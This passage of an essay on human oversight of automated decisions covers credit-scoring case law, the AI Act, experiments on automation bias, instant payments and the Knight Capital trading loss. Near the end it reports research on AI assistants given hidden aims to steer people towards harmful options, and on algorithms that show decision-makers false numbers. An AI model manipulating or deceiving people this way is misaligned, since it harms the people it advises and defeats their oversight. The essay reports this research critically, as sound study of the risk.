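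| Munich appeal court, February 2025 | Specific proof about the individual decision | Claim failed |
| Bamberg, March 2025 | Commercial use of the score, together with letters from banks | Banned purely automated scoring of the claimant and awarded €1,000 |
| Bayreuth, April 2025 | A presumption, which SCHUFA could rebut | Awarded €3,000 |
| Nuremberg appeal court, June 2025 | Specific proof about the individual decision | Claim failed |

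In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), LG Bayreuth presumed that a company which pays for a score lets it influence the decision. That is a sensible guess about influence but a weaker one about decisive influence, because people also pay for advice that they treat as only one factor. The appeal courts had a better legal argument than their results might suggest. German law already requires lenders to consider income, assets and other circumstances, so a judge cannot simply assume that a bank ignored them. But that requirement is poor evidence that the bank did consider them.

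One Bavarian ruling set a much stricter test than whether a decision draws "strongly" on the score. According to Gesetze Bayern's *Keine Unterlassungs- und Schadensersatzansprüche wegen automatisierter Bonitätsscoreermittlung durch Wirtschaftsauskunftei* (2025), a claimant who wants a general ban on the scoring must prove that a decision rested decisively and exclusively on the score. Under that test, a bank could avoid the rule by briefly checking one other document.

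Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the question of proof on 21 October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA. One claimant had received a table of all the scores the agency had sent out about him in the previous year. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the claimant's estimated chance of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in queries from the same bank, and that SCHUFA's letter to him did not explain why. An appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, how it weighted its criteria. The Federal Court overturned the four appeal rulings at least in part. It sent the cases back to Dresden, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026).

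Both sides gained something. If a refusal soon follows a SCHUFA score, judges may now presume that the score caused it. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls this the rule of lightning and thunder, and welcomes it because applicants no longer need the bank's internal memos to prove the link. But people can demand the deeper explanation only once they have lost something concrete because of a score, such as a loan or a flat. Hubrig objects that this turns a right to control one's data into a tool for limiting damage after the event.

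The objection is serious for anyone who wants to correct an error before applying for a mortgage. But for the narrower purpose of checking machine-made refusals, the Federal Court placed the right at a point where an override could still matter. The presumption is flawed because judges can learn very little from it about steering. A bank that buys a score usually does so just before deciding, so almost every refusal will come soon after a score. The rule treats an officer who signed without reading the same as one who spent an hour on the file and refused because of the applicant's income.

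A bank's own records would be better evidence, but they too need careful reading. Suppose 200 applicants score below a bank's threshold and it refuses 196 of them, or 98%, which surely counts as "almost all cases". People with low scores often also have missed payments and unstable incomes, so a careful officer might have refused most of them without seeing the score. To find out whether the score determined the refusals, one would have to look at the low-scoring applicants whose other papers were good. If the bank refused nearly all of those too, its officers were following the score.

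A legal test based on the refusal rate could also encourage a bad remedy. The bank could approve forty of the 200 at random, cut its refusal rate to 80% and argue that the score no longer determines the outcome, even though its officers would be no better at finding the score's mistakes.

### A €10 phone contract and the right to an explanation

The next important case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. Yet the information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not properly explained its assessment. The ruling became final, but the authorities in Vienna refused to enforce it. The dispute over what explanation CK could demand went to the CJEU, which ruled in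 February 2025.

According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. An expert in Vienna had wanted the agency to hand over the mathematical formula and the value it gave CK for each factor. The CJEU decided that a formula alone would not be enough, because hardly anybody could understand it, and neither would a detailed account of every step. It suggested a company might instead tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

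For the car loan, that could mean a letter saying that two late phone bills put the woman's score below the bank's threshold, and that she would have passed with only one. She can check this against her own records, and she may know that the second bill was never hers.

An explanation of this sort shifts some of the checking from the loan officer to the applicant, who has one file to read instead of forty and a much stronger reason to look for mistakes. But someone the software wrongly approves for a loan they can't afford is unlikely to ask for a review, so this check mostly catches wrongful refusals. Weapons have no equivalent check, because an army doesn't tell the people it targets why it chose them.

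Secrecy remains an obstacle because agencies argue that their methods are trade secrets and that full disclosure would help competitors, or help borrowers game the score. Under the Court's ruling, the agency must give the contested material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that normally let companies withhold anything that would reveal a trade secret. This compromise is reasonable but slow, since CK waited more than five years after winning in Austria to learn what the decision entitled her to.

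### What authorities, SCHUFA and lawmakers did next

Regulators began to enforce the new reading in 2025. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes decisions by the Austrian and Hamburg authorities. In Austria, a consumer applied online for a contract with a green electricity supplier that used scores from the agency KSV1870, and later complained with help from noyb, a Vienna privacy group. The authority prohibited KSV1870 from calculating and passing on the consumer's scores for automated decisions without consent. The Hamburg authority fined a financial company about €492,000 because its software had refused credit cards to people with good credit and the company had not properly explained the refusals when applicants asked.

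In November 2025, the Wiesbaden court that had referred the SCHUFA case to the CJEU ruled that SCHUFA had to explain a consumer's score of 85.96%. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the judgment requires the data protection authority to enforce the disclosure. Austria's highest administrative court also adopted the CJEU's test in Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), where the appellant had sarcastically asked whether it was enough that its work might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have favoured an automated decision.

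Since spring 2026, SCHUFA has been moving to a new score with twelve criteria, which it presents as more transparent. A simple score lets an officer or an applicant follow the calculation and see where it went wrong. But a parliamentary question in the Bundestag cited reports that people's ratings may change under the new system even if their payment behaviour has not.

Germany's legislators turned to the exception for decisions that national law authorises. The CJEU had left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the existing German provision on scoring qualified for it, and that court had serious doubts. Parliament has now added section 37a to the Federal Data Protection Act. The new section came into force on 20 November 2026 and gives scoring its own legal basis. Germany now permits, on conditions, a practice that the Court had found to be prohibited in principle. Because Article 22 allows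 this, it works more like a licence than a ban.

Some of the conditions may do more good than requiring a human to sign off. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) complained that a draft of section 37a would ban all use of address data. A rule like this stops a credit agency from marking people down for living in a poor street, even if nobody at the bank is paying attention. In that respect it resembles the Red Cross's proposal to limit the targets of autonomous weapons. Bitkom also argued that the draft failed to create the legal certainty it was meant to.

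The European Commission wants to loosen Article 22. In November 2025 it proposed rewriting the article as a list of conditions under which companies may automate significant decisions. The new text would also make clear that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even when a human could have made the decision. Currently, a bank that relies on the contract exception risks a court asking why an employee could not have decided instead. The proposal would largely remove that risk, though applicants would keep the right to a human review. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve the change.

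### Why the AI Act asks for awareness

The EU's AI Act addresses the same problem by regulating the software. It classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and "remain aware" of their own possible automation bias. Article 26 requires the bank that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

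Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they think it requires too little. Awareness is a state of mind, and a provider might claim to have produced it with a paragraph in the user manual. Since the Act requires oversight to be effective, they want regulators to read Article 14 as requiring measures that make the bias less likely.

Skitka's simulator experiments give them some support. Teaching students about the bias helped only partly, and on-screen reminders to verify did not help at all. A warning label would probably be one of the least useful ways to comply with Article 14, though also the cheapest.

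Their second complaint is that the Act puts the explicit duty only on the provider. The provider controls the screen and the manual, but the bank controls its loan officers' workload, targets, training and schedules, all of which can contribute to automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that banks and other users should share the duty for whatever they control. Article 26 doesn't mention the bias, so a court would have to read that duty into it.

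Enforcement would be difficult even then. A single decision seldom shows that an officer deferred too much, because the officer may have agreed with the software for good reasons. Researchers find the bias by comparing many decisions, usually in an experiment, and a regulator can rarely repeat a bank's decisions under experimental conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could instead examine the records, for instance to see whether time stamps point to a lack of attention. An officer who closed forty files in twenty minutes would need to explain how they had considered each one.

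They add that a court would need to know the right answer before it could call the officer's answer biased. This is especially difficult in lending, because a bank learns whether the people it approved repay their loans but never whether the people it refused would have. Wrongful refusals, the mistakes that Article 22 is mainly about, are therefore almost invisible in the bank's results.

A strict duty to reduce automation bias might also lead providers to protect themselves by designing systems that encourage officers to reject good advice. Some applicants would then lose loans that the software had rightly recommended. Laux and Ruschemeier suspect that the legislators chose to tolerate this. The Act names automation bias but not algorithm aversion, which implies that a human's own error is more acceptable than a machine's error that a human approves. That preference may be defensible when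 a machine recommends a strike, but it is harder to defend to someone whose sound loan application an officer has rejected on a hunch.

A bank could meet every oversight duty in the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, if its officers follow the score in almost every case despite being trained and warned. Laux and Ruschemeier draw this conclusion from the SCHUFA judgment, and it seems right. Training records alone would therefore not show that a bank's decisions fall outside Article 22.

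The Act exempts some systems from the high-risk category, including certain ones that only support a human's assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this as a gap, because a person may rely too heavily on a system that is formally just an aid. The gap largely doesn't affect credit scoring, since the exemption does not cover systems that profile people and the CJEU has confirmed that SCHUFA's scoring is profiling. The timetable matters more for now. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties for credit scoring to 2 December 2027, so nobody yet knows how regulators will apply Article 14 to a bank.

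### A right that does not depend on "solely"

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 is less well known but may matter more to the woman with the car loan. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026, and it covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 and many "buy now, pay later" offers. Article 18 gives applicants a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data.

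This wording avoids most of the argument about SCHUFA. The applicant has rights whenever software took part in the assessment, so she does not have to show that it decided alone or that the bank drew strongly on its score. She can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, give her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A bank that refuses her must also tell her about the automated processing and how to contest the result. These rules apply even if a loan officer signs the decision, so a bank cannot avoid them by adding a token signature.

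The directive does not say how thorough the review must be. The reviewer may have the same workload as the first officer and see the same score. PayTechLaw notes that neither Article 18 nor the German law implementing it specifies how much weight a lender must give to income and other circumstances. The rules leave particular doubt about very small loans, where a lender has little reason to pay anyone to look. But under the directive, the human review comes after the applicant has seen an explanation and responded to it, when a review has the best chance of finding something the software missed.

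PayTechLaw's advice to lenders shows how the older rule can turn into paperwork. It advises companies that don't want the score to count as decisive to document an overall assessment in which the score plays only a supporting part. This assessment may include documented human involvement. Banks can follow the advice by making better decisions, but less scrupulous ones can follow it just by improving their files.

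### Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since relaxed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces the general prohibition, a company may automate significant decisions on most lawful grounds if it tells people about the decisions and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

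The British definition is clearer than the European one about what a human must contribute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone who judges this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The statute thus takes account of the possibility that a machine steers the loan officer, and ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count. But the classification matters less than in the EU, because a British bank whose officers simply approve what the machine recommends may generally continue, so long as it offers the safeguards.

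Supporters of this approach can argue that it removes the incentive to pretend that a person made the decision. A bank that may openly automate doesn't need to pay someone to sign letters, and can spend the money on a smaller number of serious reviews. However, few people may ask for a review. Under either regime, a lack of complaints could mean that the bank's software is good or that its customers are badly informed.

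American federal law has never had a general rule that a human must decide on a loan. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender may not discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, religion or age. When it turns someone down, it must either state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires lenders to disclose a credit score that contributed to a refusal, along with the key factors behind that score. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, clarified that lenders must give reasons even if their algorithm is too complex to explain, so a lender that cannot produce true reasons has to use a different model.

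These duties are the same whether software or an officer refused the loan. The law relies on the quality of the reasons and the prospect of a discrimination claim, not on the officer as a check, so the critics' objection has little force against these duties. However, the prospect of a discrimination claim has weakened. Regulators long held that a lender could be liable for a policy that hit one group much harder than another without good cause, even if nobody intended it. This principle, known as disparate impact, suits algorithms well because a model can disadvantage a group without containing any reference to it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases a low priority, and in November the Bureau moved to remove the principle from its lending regulation.

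An American in the position of the woman with the car loan would probably learn sooner than a German why she was turned down, without first having to argue about who made the decision. She could dispute a mistake in her credit file. But if the file was correct and the model's assessment of her was wrong, no general federal rule would require the bank to have a person review the decision.

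## Experiments on people who lend with an algorithm's advice

Under European law, much depends on how heavily a lender relies on a score, and judges have had to infer this from how often banks refuse people with low scores. Experimenters can measure this reliance directly by showing a score to only some participants. They can also check whether participants who depart from the advice make better decisions than it would have produced.

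The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, used this method to test whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Half worked in banking and chose whom to lend to, while the other half worked in human resources and chose whom to hire.

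The applicants were real people. Some months earlier, the researchers had recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries to do two tasks. One was to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, a stand-in for job performance. In the other, each person received a "loan" of 100 points, worth €4.30, which an investment turned into 300. They could return any amount and keep the rest. On average they returned 108 points.

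The researchers then trained software to predict these results. A "generic" version used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. About a third had no advice, a third had the generic software and a third had the fair software, which graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic it used. The researchers told people which version they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants had a small incentive to choose well, because their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

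### Many overrides and no better loans

Even when the software graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair software no more often than the discriminatory software.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the study, compares participants' results with those they would have achieved by always following the advice.

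| Average result | No advice | Generic software | Fair software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points returned on a loan of 100 | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Lending: the same, following all advice | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Hiring: sums the chosen applicant solved | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: the same, following all advice | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Bankers without advice did no better than picking applicants at random. A banker who always followed the generic software could have gained 10.7 points over colleagues without advice. Bankers who had the software gained 0.7 points, about 7% of the possible gain.

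These professionals rejected the software's clearest recommendations almost half the time, which counts against the critics' second premise, that the machine's output strongly shapes the human decision. But they weren't a useful check on the software, because their rejections lost nearly all the benefit of having it. A bank with such a high override rate could still easily persuade a regulator that its officers think for themselves.

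The software's advantage may be exaggerated, because the researchers trained it on the same 528 people the professionals were choosing between and did not test it on a separate group. The lending task was also odd because the borrowers all had the money to repay and only decided how generous to be, so a banker's experience with debts and incomes was of little use. A loan officer who has worked with the same credit score for years might follow it much more closely than these professionals followed the software.

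### Steered towards discrimination all the same

Without advice, participants as a group slightly favoured women and Germans, although 51% had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. The bankers among them showed no clear preference by gender or nationality.

The fair software removed the overall preference for women. The conference paper reports that the generic software turned that preference into one for men, but the detailed results in the full report show a smaller overall change, with the reversal appearing among male participants.

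The effect on nationality bias is clearer. People with the generic software chose Italians less often. The shift was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when they decided alone. The software therefore made some of them less fair to their compatriots, even though the researchers had warned them about it.

Advice can steer people even when they reject much of it, because a small push adds up if it always goes in the same direction. Suppose software makes loan officers three percentage points less likely to choose the Italian in each pair. Over 10,000 such choices, about 300 Italians would lose a loan they would otherwise have had, and nobody could tell which ones by reading a single file.

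The fair software did not stop German participants from favouring Germans. Some researchers had feared that an unbiased score would worsen such favouritism by giving prejudiced people an accurate baseline that let them discriminate more precisely. Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign of this. People's stated preferences affected their choices about equally with and without the software.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to require a human decision to protect applicants. If the fair software had made the loans alone, it would have ignored gender and nationality and earned the lenders 114.9 points, more than any group of humans did. Ignoring gender and nationality doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since income and education can partly stand in for them. Even so, giving humans the final say in this experiment reduced the lenders' earnings and let nationality influence decisions.

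### What the professionals said guided them

Participants rated the generic software just as fair as the fair software, despite what the researchers had told them. Those who said they had relied on the advice were no more likely to have followed it than the others. A bank would therefore learn very little by asking its officers to certify that they had used independent judgment.

The researchers interviewed 13 participants, and seven of them later joined group discussions. These participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people", one said. Most did not know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination, especially by AI.

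Discrimination was also profitable for bankers in the experiment, who would have earned about five points more per loan by following the generic software than by following the fair software. An officer whose only instruction is to maximise returns has no reason to override software that discriminates profitably, however carefully they read the file.

The interviewees thought they were better than software at judging individual circumstances and doubted that it could grade an interview. They also asked for guidance on when to override it and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common such views are, but the requests are reasonable. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations should monitor the joint results of people and software instead of relying on individual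 overseers. Such monitoring would have exposed the bias against Italians, which no individual participant could have seen in twelve choices.

### Can people tell when the algorithm is wrong?

An override improves a decision only if the person can tell good advice from bad. Green and Chen tested this ability in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) with 732 Americans recruited online. Each participant read 40 profiles of real loans from the company Lending Club and estimated how likely each borrower was to default. The algorithm was trained on other loans from the same company.

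The researchers scored each estimate with the formula

score = 1 − (p − y)²

where p is the estimated probability of default, and y is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if they repaid. An estimate of 20% scores 0.96 if the borrower repays and 0.36 if they default. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement each way of presenting the algorithm achieved:

gain = (people with the algorithm − people without it) ÷ (algorithm alone − people without it)

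| What participants saw | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.757 | 0% |
| The algorithm's estimate | 0.802 | 68% |
| The algorithm's estimate, after entering their own | 0.813 | 82% |
| The algorithm's estimate, then each loan's real outcome | 0.779 | 33% |
| Algorithm alone | 0.823 | 100% |

These amateurs used the advice much better than the European professionals did, but scored lower than the algorithm. However, about 26% of the loans failed, so someone who answered "30%" every time would have scored about 0.806, slightly more than people who saw the algorithm's estimate for every loan.

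People did best when they had to commit to their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. This supports hiding a machine's classification from an air defence operator until they have entered their own, at least where there is time. Part of the benefit came from practice. Even before they saw the algorithm's estimate for a particular loan, these participants did better than people who never saw the algorithm, apparently because they had learned from its earlier estimates what a sensible answer looked like.

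Feedback had the opposite effect. A loan either fails or doesn't, and after seeing the first outcome many people began to answer 0% or 100%, which carries a heavy penalty when it is wrong. The bankers who asked for feedback might start doing the same if their employer told them only which borrowers had defaulted. They would need results for groups of similar loans to see that one in five loans rated a 20% risk fails.

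Participants were also poor at judging their own accuracy and the algorithm's. More confident participants did no better in any version of the loan task and did worse in two. Participants' ratings of the algorithm did not reflect how well it had done on the loans they saw. They relied on it more where it was more accurate only when the screen showed an explanation of which facts had raised or lowered the estimate. In a parallel task about criminal defendants, the same kind of explanation was associated with worse calibration, so it isn't a dependable remedy.

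The loan records did not include race or gender, so Green and Chen could look for bias only in the parallel task, in which 1,156 people estimated whether defendants released before trial would be arrested again or fail to appear. The algorithm did not use race, but participants could see each defendant's race. On average, they set the risk higher than the algorithm did for Black defendants and lower for white ones. The gap was 2.3 percentage points when participants were simply shown the algorithm's estimate, and 0.6 points when they had to commit to their own estimate before seeing it.

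In that task, participants used their discretion in ways that added racial bias to the algorithm's advice. Loan officers may do the same, but the experiment doesn't show that they do, and its participants had no training in either job.

### A score can change what a lender cares about

Better predictions do not always lead to better decisions. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, separated two steps that most experiments treat as one. A lender first estimates the risk that a borrower will default, then decides whether that risk is worth taking. Supporters of risk scores assume that a score improves the first step without affecting the second.

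The researchers tested this assumption on 2,140 members of the American public, some of whom decided on simulated government loans for home improvements. Such a programme has to limit defaults, but it also exists to help people on low incomes. Participants who saw a risk score predicted defaults more accurately. They also became more reluctant to lend at every level of risk, and this added reluctance reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%.

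Suppose an officer thinks an applicant has a 20% chance of defaulting and would normally approve the loan because the programme is meant for people like her. If a risk score is on the screen, the same officer may refuse the loan while still believing the chance is 20%. This can happen even when the score is perfectly accurate and the officer understands it, and the applicant then loses a loan that the programme's rules might have favoured.

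Accuracy tests wouldn't reveal this kind of steering, and requiring a human decision wouldn't prevent it. The agency could instead decide in advance how much risk the programme should accept and display that limit beside the score. The participants were again amateurs in an online task, so the size of the effect among officials who know the programme's purpose well is uncertain.

### When the loan officer knows something the model doesn't

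The best argument for letting people overrule a score is that they may know things the score leaves out, which lenders call soft information. *Forget the “killing machine”* (2026), an article from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, gives the example of a young self-employed person who has a sound business but doesn't yet have a long credit history. The woman who wants a car loan might have a signed contract for a better job that starts next month.

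A randomised trial suggests that such knowledge can improve on the machine. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with a credit scoring company and a large group of businesses that let their customers pay later. Half of the businesses, chosen at random, received a slider that let them adjust the machine's score to reflect their own judgment. *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) reports that late payments fell more and customers placed bigger orders where the slider led businesses to depart from the recommended credit limit.

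These businesses made credit decisions every month about companies they traded with, so they had more chances to learn what the score left out than a bank officer who meets an applicant once.

A Chinese lender has tried several ways of deciding on loans to small firms, typically of a few hundred thousand yuan. According to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a presentation about the company, people decided alone until 2020 and an AI decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then brought back loan officers to decide after seeing the AI's recommendations. No law required this, so the company presumably thought the officers were worth their wages.

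Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) analysed that lender's records in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. Officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, such as a firm's business prospects, support from the owner's family or the story behind a lawsuit. They added less where their own interests were more likely to conflict with the company's. But the lender did not assign soft information at random, and officers may have looked for it where it was most likely to increase profit.

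*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), by contrast, reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits than a lender's human process and had 6.8% lower default rates. People and the algorithm performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans. People did much worse on riskier and more complex ones, while the algorithm's performance stayed fairly steady.

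This is surprising because human judgment is supposed to help in complex cases. One explanation is that complex cases also leave more room for self-interest. The gap was wider around approval thresholds where an underwriter's interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. Staff who are paid for each loan they approve, for instance, have a reason to judge doubtful applications favorably. The experiment compared the algorithm with a human process and didn't test people who could overrule the algorithm, so it doesn't directly contradict the slider trial.

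Soft information also takes time to weigh. In *Making Sense of Soft Information*, Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2018) found that using soft information at a large American credit union led to worse loans when officers were busy. A busy officer might therefore do better to follow the score, even if a colleague with more time would be right to question it.

Encouraging loan officers to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically may also help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports that officers made more accurate and fairer decisions with this encouragement in a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University. Skitka had less success telling students at a flight simulator to verify the computer's instructions. Loan officers can stop and read the rest of the file, while the students had to keep tracking a moving target.

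Together, the field studies suggest that discretion helps when loan officers have relevant knowledge the model lacks, time to consider it and no private reason to misuse it. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment overrode the software even though they had no such knowledge, since it used almost everything they could see. A bank could discourage such overrides by asking officers to record the new information behind each one, then checking whether the loans they approved against the model's advice performed as well as the rest.

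### Software that steers on purpose

In the experiments so far, nobody designed the advice to move people away from their own judgment. The theoretical paper *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) examines what happens when an algorithm learns how a particular decision-maker behaves and adjusts its recommendations to compensate.

One of its examples is a loan manager who is unjustifiably lenient towards applicants of his own racial group. An algorithm that has learned this from his past decisions could give those applicants lower scores to offset his leniency. Another manager overreacts to small risks. The algorithm could show him a default risk closer to zero than its real estimate, so that he makes roughly the decision he would have made if he treated probabilities sensibly.

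In both cases, the manager is shown a false number to improve his decision. If nobody tells him, this is manipulation, even though it is well meant. He also can't act as a check, because he can't notice an error in an estimate he never sees. The method could fail if he found out, since he might start adjusting his decisions to offset the change. A lender could avoid the deception by telling the manager about his record or by having someone else handle the cases he judges badly.

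A company could use the same technique for its own benefit. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could steer people against their own interests. The study randomly assigned 233 people to discuss financial and emotional decisions, such as what to buy or how to handle a conflict, with one of three AI assistants. The first tried to help. The second had a hidden aim of pushing people towards a worse option, and the third had the same aim plus a set of psychological tactics for achieving it.

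In the financial decisions, about 60% of people who talked to either manipulative assistant moved towards harmful options, compared with 36% of those who talked to the helpful one. In the emotional decisions, the figures were about 42% and 13%. The helpful assistant's figures show that many people would have moved in a bad direction anyway. The manipulative assistants' hidden aim added roughly 25 percentage points in the financial decisions, which is still a large effect for one conversation.

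The psychological tactics made no noticeable difference, so a law that only listed forbidden tactics might miss most of the harm. A rule against the hidden aim would fit the result better, but an investigator would need to see the assistant's instructions to enforce it.

The participants judged imagined situations and had no documents to consult, so the figures can't be applied directly to a bank. But an assistant that advises loan officers could also have a hidden aim, for example if its supplier earned a fee on every approved loan. Encouraging officers to question the software might then backfire, because an assistant that writes fluently, unlike a score, can respond to each doubt with another argument for approval.

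## Payments and trading that move too fast for human approval

A loan officer can spend an afternoon on a difficult loan application, but banks have to make many other decisions within seconds. A law requiring a person to approve each of these would end the services that depend on that speed.

Instant bank transfers are a clear example of payments that move too fast for human approval. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* has required euro-area banks to receive them since January 2025 and to let customers send them since October 2025. According to the European Parliament's *Ensuring euro money transfers arrive within ten seconds*, the money must arrive within ten seconds, at any hour, on any day, and the payer must be told within the same ten seconds whether it has arrived. In that time, the bank's software also checks that the payer has the funds and looks for signs of fraud,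 such as an unusually large transfer to a new recipient at three in the morning.

An employee could glance at a fraud score in that time and press a button, but could not phone the customer or look into the recipient. The employee would know only what the software showed, so requiring their approval would add staff costs and delay without providing an independent check.

A human does make the initial decision to pay. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the bank must compare the recipient's name with the account number and warn the customer of a mismatch before they confirm. This warning is meant to steer people, and few would object to it. But some fraudsters work by getting the victim to approve the payment. A fraudster who has persuaded someone by phone to "rescue" their savings may also have told them to ignore the warning.

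Customers can also ask their bank to cap instant transfers per day or per payment. The cap still applies when the customer no longer suspects anything. But the regulation lets customers change it at any time before they place a payment order, so a fraudster can first talk the victim into raising it.

The regulation requires banks to check their customers against the EU's sanctions lists at least once a day. Banks do not repeat this check during the ten seconds of each instant transfer.

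### What trading firms must do instead

EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer sets details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with limited or no human intervention. The definition resembles the one agreed in Geneva for autonomous weapons, but EU law permits algorithmic trading under conditions set mainly in Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's central law on financial markets, and in technical standards from 2017.

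A firm must test a new algorithm away from the live market, and someone designated by senior management must authorise its release. Once it is running, automatic controls must stop orders that are too large or too far from the market price, and cap the number of messages the firm sends. A throttle must also switch the system off after an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, and keep it off until a designated employee turns it back on. This limit resembles the cap on a drone's strikes that negotiators discussed in Geneva.

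Staff must also monitor trading as it happens and receive alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

The market access rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010 covers brokers with direct access to exchanges. Their controls must address erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

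Of these measures, only live monitoring and the kill switch depend on someone noticing trouble while the machine is trading. The automatic limits work even if no one is watching, as do limits on a weapon's area and duration.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a routine software update.

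Knight had changed its router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on. When the market opened, the old function started sending orders and did not stop when it had bought or sold enough.

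The router sent more than 4 million orders to fill 212 customer orders, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

From 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and named the old function. Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees did not usually read them when they arrived. This looks like an omission error, but staff probably missed the fault because they hadn't read the warnings, not because they trusted the machine too much.

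Staff suspected the new code and made things worse by removing it from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then began running the old function too.

The control that would have stopped the loss was simple. Knight had a tool for monitoring risk, but it was not linked to the system that sent orders, so nothing stopped automatically when the firm passed its capital limits, as Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains. The account in which the unwanted shares were piling up even had a limit of $2 million, which was connected to nothing that could enforce it. A rough calculation shows what that connection would have been worth:

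unwanted positions per second = $6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million

At that average pace, Knight would have reached the $2 million limit in less than a second. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, it would have lost about $140,000 by then.

A kill switch would have helped less, because someone would first have had to understand what was happening and decide to press it, while the firm was losing about $10 million a minute. Cancelling unexecuted orders does not undo completed trades, and it achieves little if a faulty program keeps sending new orders.

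Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule. The SEC also found fault with the chief executive's annual certificate, which did not certify that the controls met the rule. Making a named person answer for a system gives that person a reason to check it, but they can still end up signing without checking, as a loan officer can.

Automatic limits also have drawbacks. If many firms' limits trip during the same fall in prices, those firms stop buying just when others need to sell. Somebody also has to choose the limit, and one set high enough never to interrupt profitable trading may be too high to prevent a disaster.

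### Agents that hold or spend money

Knight's faulty router followed fixed instructions, but an AI agent can plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, which makes it harder to predict what it will do with an account.

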